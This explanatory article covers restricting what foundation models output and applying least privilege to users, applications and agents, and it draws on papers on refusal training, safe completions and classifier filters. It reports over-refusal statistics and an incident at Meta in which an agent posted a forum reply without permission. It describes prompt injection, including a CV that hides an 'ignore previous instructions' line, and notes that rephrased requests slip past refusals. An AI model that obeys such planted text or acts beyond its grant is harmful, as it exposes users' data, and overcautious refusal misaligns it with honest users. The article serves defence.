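# Limiting What a Foundation Model May Output, and Least-Privilege Access for Users and Applications

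## What can be limited, and who the parties are

A foundation model is a large neural network, trained on a broad body of text and other data, that can answer questions, write prose and code, and operate other software. Most people use one over a network. The provider, the company that runs the model, sells access through an API, an interface to which other programs send requests. Developers build applications on the API, and users work with these or with the provider's own applications. Providers and developers both limit what the model may tell whom. They also apply least privilege, an older rule from computer security under which each user, program or request gets only the access its legitimate task needs. Every such limit also turns away some honest requests, and those matter as well as what the limit prevents.

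An office assistant that can search all of a company's files can expose confidential information to employees. In a comic sketch posted on TikTok on 1 December 2026, an employee called Brenda asks Microsoft's Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. The assistant finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. The sketch is fictional, but such leaks do happen. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, quotes Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, who has seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it.

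Copilot can expose confidential documents without bypassing any access controls. Microsoft says it shows users only what they already have permission to view, but those permissions may be too broad. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* describes IT departments that had set their HR software to "allow all" because choosing specific users was too much bother. This did little harm while ordinary employees had no tool for finding the documents. Once Copilot arrived, some of them could read an executive's inbox. Bargury's explanation is that the designers of permission systems relied on the effort of searching to deter curious people, but that effort does not deter software.

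### The path of a request

Suppose Brenda's employer had built the assistant itself, on a provider's API. Brenda is then the user and her employer the developer. When she types her question, the application puts a system prompt before it, with standing instructions on what the assistant is for and how it should behave. (OpenAI calls the developer's version a developer message and keeps "system message" for its own text.) The application also adds earlier turns of the conversation and passages from any files found by a search. Together, these make up the context, which is all the information the model has for this request apart from what it learned in training.

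The application sends the context to the API, where the provider may insert further instructions. Software there splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the whole sequence to compute which tokens are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Some models first write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, which the provider may withhold. The provider can then run the answer through an output filter, a separate classifier that blocks forbidden classes of content, and the developer can run another before Brenda sees anything.

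The model often needs tools, which are programs it can call to do things like search files or send email. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes the loop for using them. A message at the start lists the available tools and the syntax for each. The model writes a message addressed to one of them, the program runs, and its result is added to the conversation as a new message. The model then runs again on the longer conversation, and the loop repeats until the model ends its turn. An agent is a model that works through this loop with some autonomy, taking many steps between human instructions. The model itself only writes requests, which ordinary software carries out or rejects.

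The user's identity is lost along this path. According to OpenAI, the model in an API application cannot detect whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. Developers can also send any conversation history they like, including "assistant" messages that the model did not generate. Brenda logged in to her employer's application, so only the application can establish that she is Brenda and not the head of HR.

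Providers train their models to rank the parties' instructions. OpenAI revised its Spec in October 2026, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the arrangement: OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. The 2025 version gave text returned by tools no authority of its own, so a model should treat a sentence on a web page as information, not as an instruction. This is a training target, and OpenAI conceded in the same document that its production models did not yet fully meet it. Even if a model did, the ranking would only determine whose instructions it follows, not whether anyone has the right to see a file.

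### Least privilege and denial by default

The theory of such checks dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Teachers still use the list, which Levchenko (2017) reprinted in *Principles* for a course on computer security.

Under least privilege, every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this mainly to limit damage from accident or error, and malice was a lesser concern. They added that because fewer programs hold each privilege, fewer need an audit when someone suspects misuse.

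Their rule of fail-safe defaults covers cases for which nobody has made a rule. "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion," they wrote, so that the system refuses access unless something permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to permit something, the system refuses a legitimate user, and the error soon surfaces. If the designer instead relies on a list of prohibitions and forgets one, the system allows access it should refuse, and normal use may never reveal the error. HR software set to "allow all" is a mistake that can go unnoticed in this way. A companion principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, and therefore a reliable way to identify who is asking.

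Denying access by default is practical for files because someone can usually say who needs, for example, the payroll records. Denying answers by default would severely limit a general-purpose model's usefulness, since nobody can list in advance the questions that honest people will ask. An output filter therefore allows answers unless they fall in a forbidden class. This is the exclusion design that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against, and as they predicted, its mistakes in allowing access can go unnoticed. People complain about over-refusal, the blocking of a request that deserved an answer, but someone who asked for a harmful answer and got it has no reason to report it.

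The paper's glossary also defines terms for the parties and their permissions. A principal is the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so the unit of accountability. It can be a person, an organisation or a program, such as Brenda, her employer or the assistant. A grant is a permission that a principal receives, limited in scope and duration. Its scope specifies which data or actions it covers, such as reading one calendar. AI companies sometimes use "principal" differently. Anthropic calls itself, the developers on its API and the end users the "principals" of its model Claude, but this use of the word concerns whom the model should help and how, and doesn't imply an access check.

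### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Treating the assistant as a principal with its own grants creates a problem when it acts at the request of someone who has less authority than it does.

The standard illustration of the problem comes from *The Confused Deputy*, in which Hardy describes a compiler at the time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and staff had given it permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because of this permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

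Every component had worked as designed. The compiler had authority from both the licence and the person running it, but could not specify which it was using. Hardy proposed using capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and authorise its use. A user who wants output written to a file must then give the compiler a token for that file, and a user without access to the billing file does not have one.

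Language models bring the problem back in a worse form. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no direct contact with the system and only writes something that it will later process.

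David C's title draws a comparison with a well-known attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a command. Parameterised queries prevent that attack by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the user's text as an instruction. A model, however, predicts the next token from a single sequence, with no built-in difference between instruction and data, and David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Training can make the model favour the developer's instructions, and marking off outside text also helps, but he doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

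If that is right, the protection has to come from limiting the deputy's privileges. David C passes on a rule from a public exchange between two developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have only the tools its owner would give a stranger. This would make the assistant less useful, since much of its appeal is that it acts on what it reads. OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers, put this danger, prompt injection, first in its 2026 ranking of risks to applications built on language models, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

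### Four things to limit

The provider is the first party responsible for limiting access to knowledge in the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, cite a red-team study, in which researchers played the attacker and a model gave simple instructions for cultivating the plague bacterium. The provider can train the model to decline such requests, filter its answers, or reserve sensitive help for customers whose identity it has verified. A developer can narrow one application, for example by keeping a recipe assistant from answering microbiology questions, but the same person can open another application that runs on the same model. Rauba and colleagues observe that providers give every user identical weights, and that the capability remains in those weights after training and filtering. They propose restricting the internal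 computation that a request can reach.

The developer is responsible for protecting private data in the context, such as Brenda's restructuring file, because the provider cannot tell which employee may read which document. The developer can tell only if the permissions are right, and with a bought-in product like Copilot, the customer's own IT department sets them. Software faults add to the risk. John notes that in February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent and Drafts folders, despite policies that should have blocked it.

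A provider or developer may also want to limit what a model reveals about itself, including its system prompt, its reasoning trace and the documents used to train it. Soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Richard Weiss got the model to recite a long text on its core values. The text was not in the system prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the model had learned it in training. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) records that Anthropic published the full document in January 2026. No harm seems to have followed, but the episode shows that a provider has only weak control over whether a model recites what it has learned. Withholding a separate part of the output gives a provider much firmer control. OpenAI does not return its models' hidden reasoning to developers or users, except potentially in summary, and the API can enforce this whatever the model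 writes. Developers can ask a model to keep its system prompt secret, but leaving passwords and customer names out of the prompt is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model complying.

Actions taken through tools are the last of the four. The developer, or the company deploying the agent, has the most control over them because its software executes the calls, although a provider has the same control over tools that it runs itself. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an incident at Meta in which an engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted a reply there without permission. An employee acted on the advice, which exposed large amounts of company data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Analysing the question required only read access to the forum.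 Limiting the agent to that access would have stopped it from posting the reply, though the colleague could still have passed on the same bad advice.

### Why a model is not a file server

On a file server, a restructuring plan is an object with a name, an owner and a list of people who may open it. Complete mediation works there because there is a distinct object to guard and a moment when somebody requests it. A model's weights have no equivalent, because what the model has learned about dangerous bacteria is spread over numbers that also produce its answers on medicine and brewing. An administrator therefore cannot attach a list of permitted readers to that knowledge. A refusal is also less final than it is on a server, because models usually choose their tokens with some randomness. Rauba and colleagues point out that someone who keeps asking can still reach a capability behind a filter.

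Information in the context is hard to limit because the model mixes what it reads, so any part of an answer may depend on anything the model has read for that request, even if the answer doesn't quote it. In the sketch, Brenda gets the name of the file and the advice to "consider transition-focused goals". Without the file name and the date, she can still guess from the advice that she will lose her job. A filter that looked for the wording of the plan would let that advice through. This is an example of leakage, which is what an observer learns about protected information from outputs, including outputs that never state it.

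A conventional access check works for private data just before a document enters the context, while it is still a file with an owner and a list of readers. If the list is out of date, an HR manager missing from it gets a worse answer and may not know why. Such a check doesn't work for knowledge in the weights, which is in place before any user arrives, so the provider has to judge each request by what the user wants, who the user is, and what harm the answer could do.

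## Deciding what to withhold and from whom

Before choosing a filter or any other mechanism, a provider or developer needs a written policy on which requests to answer, and for whom. To write it, they have to list the users and what they want to do, name the harms that misuse could cause, and estimate how much the model's answers would add to what people can already find. They can then sort requests into three classes: always allowed, dual-use and never allowed. The answer to a dual-use request, such as how to exploit a software flaw, can be used for both legitimate work and harm.

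The list of users comes first because it shows who each restriction would hurt. Without the list, someone writing a rule against discussing poisons might overlook the nurses and worried parents who also ask about them.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives a method for identifying the harms. It is a draft guideline, numbered AI 800-1, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, the American standards agency. A provider following the method writes a threat profile for each kind of misuse, covering who the attacker is, what chain of tasks leads to the harm, and which of those tasks the model could help with. One capability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a government would use an automated search for software flaws differently.

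The chain of tasks matters because a model rarely helps with all of it. In biology, the institute separates technical barriers, such as hands-on laboratory skill, from operational ones, such as equipment, materials and money. A model can lower the technical barriers a good deal, but it can lower the operational ones only indirectly, by suggesting substitutes or minimum requirements. Someone who gets past only the technical barriers may still be unable to do much harm.

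### How much an answer adds

Marginal uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm with the model, compared with the tools they already have, such as a search engine. For one group of people and one kind of harm, a rough estimate is:

added harm = number who try × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

Suppose 200 novices and 20 experts would attempt the same harmful task (the figures here are invented). The model raises the novices' chance of success from 1% to 4% and the experts' from 60% to 62%. This adds six successes among the novices (200 × 0.03) and 0.4 among the experts (20 × 0.02). A single average for all 220 would hide this difference. The institute also says that access to a model matters less where an attacker was already likely to succeed.

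The estimate should be made for each answer rather than for the topic as a whole. A search engine can find a published laboratory protocol, but a model may also be able to diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. Both concern the same topic, but the diagnosis adds more to what a user could already find.

Researchers measure uplift by giving the same task to two groups, only one of which can use the model. The institute considers laboratory studies the most comprehensive, but they are expensive. For dangerous agents, it suggests a safe substitute, such as synthesising a harmless virus that poses similar technical problems. It warns against looking only at averages, because a few participants who improve greatly may be the main danger. A provider without the money for such a study can compare its model with one that others have tested. If the tested model gave worrying uplift and the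 new one does much worse on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the provider might judge the new one's risk manageable.

These methods are still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 2027 on a first draft of guidance devoted to the subject. (SI is short for super intelligence.)

The choice of baseline can also mislead. AI 800-1 counts existing models among the tools an attacker already has. If every provider compares its new model with its competitors' latest models, each release may seem to add little while the help available to attackers keeps growing. A second comparison with a fixed baseline, such as a search engine and textbooks, would show this growth.

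### The three classes in different domains

The same three classes work in biology, cyber security and personal data, but a request's class depends on different facts in each field. The examples below are illustrative.

| Domain | Always allowed | Dual-use | Never allowed | What mostly decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | How vaccines work | Troubleshooting a virology experiment | Help with spreading a pathogen as a weapon | How severe the harm is and how practical the help |
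| Cyber security | How a common type of attack works | Finding an exploitable flaw in a particular system | Running ransomware against a hospital | Whether the system's owner has agreed |
| Personal data | A minister's voting record | Contact details for a private person | Tracking a stranger's movements for a stalker | Who is asking, about whom, and why |

In biology, much of the decision about what to withhold depends on the content of the request. AI 800-1 classes literature reviews and experiment planning as "mixed dual-use", with many legitimate applications and some potential for misuse. It classes laboratory troubleshooting and synthesis of agents as "high-impact dual-use", and weaponisation and evading biosecurity checks as "predominantly harmful". Even this last class has a legitimate use, since red teams must test whether a model would help, so "never allowed" means never allowed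 for the public, with an exception for authorised testers. The usage policies that Anthropic and OpenAI issued in autumn 2025 both forbid work on biological weapons. Forbidding that work is easier than deciding how much laboratory help to give someone who never mentions weapons, which the ban leaves open.

In cyber security, an attacker and a defender may send identical requests. OpenAI's policy forbids breaking into another's system. Anthropic's forbids exploiting flaws without the owner's authorisation, but the company said it would continue to support the same work when the owner consents. The text of a request cannot prove consent, which is one reason both companies have separate access rules for verified security professionals. The institute suggests giving these professionals a model first so they can fix bugs before wider release, but for chemical and biological risks it says safeguards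 may have to be highly effective from the start.

Marginal uplift is a poor basis for deciding whether to withhold personal data. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires the model to withhold private information about people even if it is available somewhere online. The model may give a public official's office telephone number but not the personal one. A search engine might supply either, but the official could still get unwanted calls at night if the model gave out the personal number. In an application with its own records, what to withhold depends on what the user is authorized to see. For example, the model should give Anna's address to the HR manager who handles her pay, but not to a colleague she has reported for harassment.

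### Permitting all but a list, or only a list

A general assistant normally uses a deny-list and answers everything except forbidden classes of request, while a narrow application can use an allow-list and answer only the requests its developer planned for. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to base access on permission rather than exclusion, which is practical for a narrow application because someone can list the permitted requests.

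A deny-list allows requests that nobody foresaw, while an allow-list refuses them. A deny-list must also catch disguised versions of forbidden requests. The institute notes that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply when an adversary rephrases them. Disguised requests can also get past an allow-list, for instance if someone asks a cooking assistant for a "recipe" for explosives. Restricting answers to a fixed format as well as to approved topics removes most of that danger.

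A bank might want an assistant for routine enquiries. Its staff would read through past questions, pick the common ones, and decide what a customer should receive for each.

| Topic | What the customer receives | Source of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Card fees abroad | One sentence giving the fee for the named country | The bank's fee table |
| Branch hours | Address and opening times | The branch directory |
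| Blocked payment | Date, amount and how to confirm the payment | The customer's own records |
| Anything else | Transfer to a member of staff | None |

A bank customer writes, "Will it cost me anything to use my card in Japan?" The model returns only a topic code and a country. Ordinary software checks that the code is on the list and that the country exists, looks up the fee, and puts it into a sentence that the bank's staff wrote. If the model returns anything else, the software transfers the customer to a person. Customers never see text the model wrote, so a customer who tricks the model can get a wrong topic but not instructions for making explosives. When a customer asks about a blocked payment, the software identifies them from the login, not from the message.

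Asking why the bank blocked a payment is dual-use, because an honest customer wants the reason and a thief with a stolen card would use it to avoid the next block. The bank therefore gives the details needed to release the payment but not the rule that stopped it, so an honest customer can complete the payment without learning why it was blocked. This is controlled disclosure, which means giving enough of an answer to serve the request while withholding the harmful part.

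A design this restrictive handles unusual questions badly. A widow asking what happens to the standing orders on a joint account, for example, has to wait for a member of staff. The bank could let the model write freely from approved help pages, which would give more customers an immediate answer. But it would then have to guard against wrong or manipulated answers, probably with an output filter that makes errors of its own. As a middle course, the bank can keep a record of transfers to staff and use it to choose which topics to add next.

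### What the EU and NIST ask for

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose safety and security chapter appeared on 10 July 2025, gives examples of measures that may be appropriate for providers. They can monitor and filter a model's inputs and outputs, or train it to refuse certain requests. They can also stage access, for instance by limiting the API to vetted users at first and widening it as experience accumulates. The law firm BCLP also describes these measures as examples, so providers can sign the Code without committing to any particular filter or access tier. They must still set criteria for acceptable risk and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.

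According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose advanced models carry "systemic risk" under Article 55 of the AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but these providers must meet the Act's obligations either way. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that they may show compliance by other appropriate methods. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement, which includes requests for information and model recalls, was set to begin a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations outside Europe.

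AI 800-1 has more detail on who should get what. The institute advises providers to block, modify or otherwise limit unsafe queries and responses, and to restrict users who try to get around safeguards. High-risk capabilities should go to users with a lower risk of misuse, in settings that are easier to monitor. For chemistry and biology, it proposes these access tiers as an example:

- Mixed dual-use capabilities may merit basic identity verification and monitoring.
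- High-impact dual-use capabilities may also merit proof of institutional affiliation and closer monitoring.
- Predominantly harmful capabilities may merit highly restricted access, with continuous monitoring and strong security.

Taken literally, the lowest of these tiers would require an identity check for an ordinary literature review, because the institute classes that task as mixed dual-use. For a general assistant, this seems a heavy burden for a small gain. The middle tier could exclude independent researchers who do legitimate work but have no institution to vouch for them. The institute acknowledges that safeguards can impede research and reduce privacy, and it tells providers to confirm that a safeguard works before relying on it.

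AI 800-1 is not binding. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes it as voluntary best practice. NIST invited comments until 15 March 2025 and still listed AI 800-1 as a second public draft in March 2026. A provider can use its threat profiles and tiers but cannot claim that doing so meets a legal standard.

### Whether to withhold what is already public

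The hardest entries to decide on a deny-list are those covering knowledge that anyone can find in a library. Opponents of withholding it say that doing so mainly burdens learners, who far outnumber attackers, and that a determined attacker will rephrase the question, use another model or read the original papers. AI 800-1 gives them some support, accepting that existing tools may serve bad actors better than a foundation model and that controls on physical materials may do much more to determine the real risk.

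Defenders reply that finding information is different from being able to use it. Rauba and colleagues concede that dangerous information exists elsewhere, but they argue that making a biological weapon used to require years of education, and that a model removes this barrier by explaining each step to anyone. They also argue that a small risk per conversation adds up when more than a billion people use language models.

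Rauba and colleagues assert this loss of a barrier without measuring it, and other studies have had mixed results. The 2024 RAND red-team study they quote found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone, but the models it tested are now long out of date. In a comparable trial that Anthropic ran in 2025 before releasing Claude Opus 4, participants with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. Both studies graded written plans, so neither shows whether a novice could carry one out in a laboratory.

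Even if refusals stop few attackers, it matters which ones they stop. The institute expects basic API restrictions and identity checks to keep out unsophisticated actors, who gain the most from a model's help. This is a good reason to withhold tailored, step-by-step help where a single success could kill many people, but a much weaker reason to withhold general explanations, which students need most and which do little to replace the skill an attack requires.

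## Limiting the content of answers

Once a provider has decided what to withhold, it can train the model to withhold it, check each request with an input filter, and check the answer with an output filter as the model generates it. A developer whose application needs only a few kinds of answer can also force the output into a fixed format. Large providers usually combine training with filters, because each stops some harmful requests that the other misses.

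### Refusal training

After a model has learned language from its main training data, providers usually teach it to refuse in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (often another model) scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader gives high scores for refusing forbidden requests and complying with allowed ones.

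Training a model to refuse changes its weights, so the limit adds almost nothing to the cost of a request and works in every application built on the model. Its weakness is that the model has to decide from the request alone, so it learns to judge what the user seems to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) put two versions of one question to o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. Both versions asked for the same electrical details for igniting a firework composition from a distance. o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused outright the one that sounded slightly more sinister, so at least one of these decisions was wrong.

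A flat refusal also doesn't help people who ask for honest reasons. A licensed fireworks technician who happened to use the second wording would get a one-line apology and no suggestion of where else to look.

### Safe completions

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed judging the answer instead of the request, a method they call safe completion. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5 in August 2025. It is a form of controlled disclosure that the model learns in training.

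Each training prompt belongs to a safety category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, with a written specification of what an answer may contain. In the fine-tuning step, a reasoning model receives the prompt and the specification and writes a reasoning trace and an answer. A judge model discards unsafe results. The final training example omits the specification, so the new model must learn to apply the rules without seeing them. It learns to answer harmless questions directly and to give high-level guidance where the details are restricted. If even a partial answer would be unsafe, it declines, gives a reason and suggests an alternative.

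In the reinforcement learning step, one grader scores the answer's helpfulness *h* from 0 to 1 and another scores its safety *s* from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

reward = *h* × *s*

With invented scores, four possible answers to a dual-use question might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| An overview with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
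| An overview and a pointer to professional standards | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a seriously unsafe answer scores low however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but also scores low. The helpfulness score also credits indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a lawful alternative, so the model can still improve its score when it must decline a request.

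OpenAI had to rewrite its policy on illicit behaviour to fit this approach. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse any prompt that requested, or closely resembled a request for, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy restricts answers that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. Intent still matters, but only if a user states a wish to do harm, in which case the model should refuse even information that it would give to others.

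GPT-5 did not give the currents or battery types when asked the neutral version of the fireworks question. It pointed to professional standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. A technician who asked neutrally is worse off than with o3, which would have supplied the numbers, though one who used the sinister wording is probably better off.

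Yuan and colleagues measured the effect with two pairs of models. The models in one pair differed only in their safety training, while those in the other, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. All four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, answering each prompt four times. A grading model marked every answer safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

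On dual-use prompts, GPT-5's answers were safe 9 percentage points more often than o3's. The training method accounts for part of this difference, since safe completion also made dual-use answers safer, and slightly more helpful, in the controlled pair. On malicious prompts, helpfulness in the controlled pair rose by more than a full point, but a model can score higher without telling a malicious user anything they wanted to know, because the scale gives a flat refusal 1 and a refusal with some safety education 2.

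Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the grading model. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. For the controlled pair of models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The rest were ties.

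On 620 prompts related to biological risk, safe completion raised helpfulness by about half a point in the controlled pair and left safety unchanged, so the benefit went to honest users. Among the released models, GPT-5's unsafe answers were also milder than o3's. Graders put 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers in the two most harmful of four classes, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Later work has tried to improve refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to a refusal without changing which requests the model refuses.

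Training alone has become much stronger since GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is one of the documents that providers publish with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. It gives results on biology prompts for the model without its filters:

| Kind of prompt | What the score counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe answers | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use | Safe answers | 91.1% | 97.0% |
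| Benign | No needless refusal | 98.9% | 97.8% |

In biology, unsafe answers to severe prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while needless refusals of benign ones doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better at both handling harmful requests and avoiding needless refusals, which may be true across all topics even though needless refusals rose in biology.

### Input and output filters

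Because a filter is separate from the model, it can catch a harmful answer that the model's training failed to prevent. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built two filters for Anthropic's Claude models, one to check the user's input and one to check the model's output.

They began with a written list of rules, which they called a constitution (a different document from the one that describes Claude's values). For chemical weapons, the restricted list included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list included naming common medicines and explaining school chemistry. The permitted list matters as much as the restricted one because a filter without it tends to block harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones.

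A language model generated training data from the rules by writing requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translated and rephrased the examples to vary them, and the researchers added simulated attacks and ordinary harmless text. To cover a new danger, a provider can write a new rule and generate fresh data without waiting for real attacks.

The output filter has to work while the answer is still appearing, since people expect to see text as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, given the part written so far:

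p(complete answer harmful | tokens 1 to *k*)

During training, each partial answer is given the label of the full answer. In use, software stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. It cannot take back what the user has already read, so stopping too late may disclose something harmful, while stopping too soon cuts off harmless answers. In one test, an implementation error let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

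Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack the system. A model with no safety training answered these prompts with harmful detail about 16% of the time. Refusal training reduced this only to 14%. An input filter reduced it to 2%, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5%.

That version was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. In tests on simulated attacks seeking information about chemical weapons, the new filtered system blocked 95%, compared with 14% for Claude with refusal training alone. The filters caused about 19 additional refusals in 5,000 ordinary conversations (0.38%) and increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

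The 0.38% figure applies only to rules about chemical weapons. When the researchers used the same methods with the broader rules from their first test, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. Honest questions about chemistry also set off the filters more often than other questions did.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Even if a filter has a low error rate, nearly all the requests it blocks can be harmless. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and its filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day the filter would block about 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

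- Harmful requests: 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100
- Harmful requests stopped: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Honest requests blocked: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one block in 106 is correct. The filter may still be worthwhile if the 95 correctly blocked requests could have led to many deaths and the 10,000 wrongly blocked people lost a minute each. But those people are more likely than a random sample of users to be nurses, chemistry teachers and toxicologists, and the same ones will be blocked repeatedly.

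For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about 95 honest requests a day, or roughly 1 in 100,000. The rate of wrongful blocks would have to be about as low as the rate of harmful requests. A single classifier is unlikely to reach that rate without missing many more harmful requests.

A second classifier can check the requests that the first one flags. Suppose it blocks 95% of the harmful requests that reach it and 2% of the honest ones. The 2% rate is high because these honest requests already looked suspicious enough for the first classifier to flag them. The provider then blocks 200 honest requests instead of 10,000, but stops 90 harmful ones instead of 95.

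The provider can recover most of those five by making the first filter more sensitive. This is acceptable because a flag now leads to another check instead of a refusal. If the first filter flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of honest ones, about 500,000 requests go on to the second filter. Most of the additional honest requests are easy to clear, so the second filter might wrongly block only 0.2% of the honest requests it receives.

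| Design | Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | Honest requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Second filter checks what the first would block | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| More sensitive first filter, then the second | 94 | 1,000 | 8.6% |

The last design stops almost as much harm as the single filter but makes only a tenth as many wrongful blocks. It also runs the second classifier on only 5% of traffic, so that classifier can be large and slow. The gain depends on the two filters making different mistakes, because the second check prevents few wrongful blocks if both filters flag the same legitimate questions.

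### Two-stage filters in practice

Using a check that needs little processing to decide where to run one that needs more is an old idea in computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

They first replaced the input filter with a classifier that takes both the request and the answer as input, since some answers look harmless without the question. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious failures but increased the filters' compute use by 50%. Adding a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one, brought compute use well below the original level.

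The final version uses a linear probe as its low-compute stage. As a model generates text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability of harm. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

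Two changes to its training made the probe reliable enough to use on partial answers. The first averages its scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word cannot trigger it. The second deals with harmful and harmless answers that begin the same way. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, although the opening is harmless. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it is not penalised for scoring the opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

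In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. The arithmetic above requires the two to make different mistakes, which they tend to do more than a pair of separate classifiers does.

| System | Computing cost, earlier filters = 100 | Serious failures per million test prompts | Production requests refused |
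|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in extra computing, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the model, down from 23.7%. The evidence on security is weaker. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous system's rate, they would have expected to find one or two, so the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

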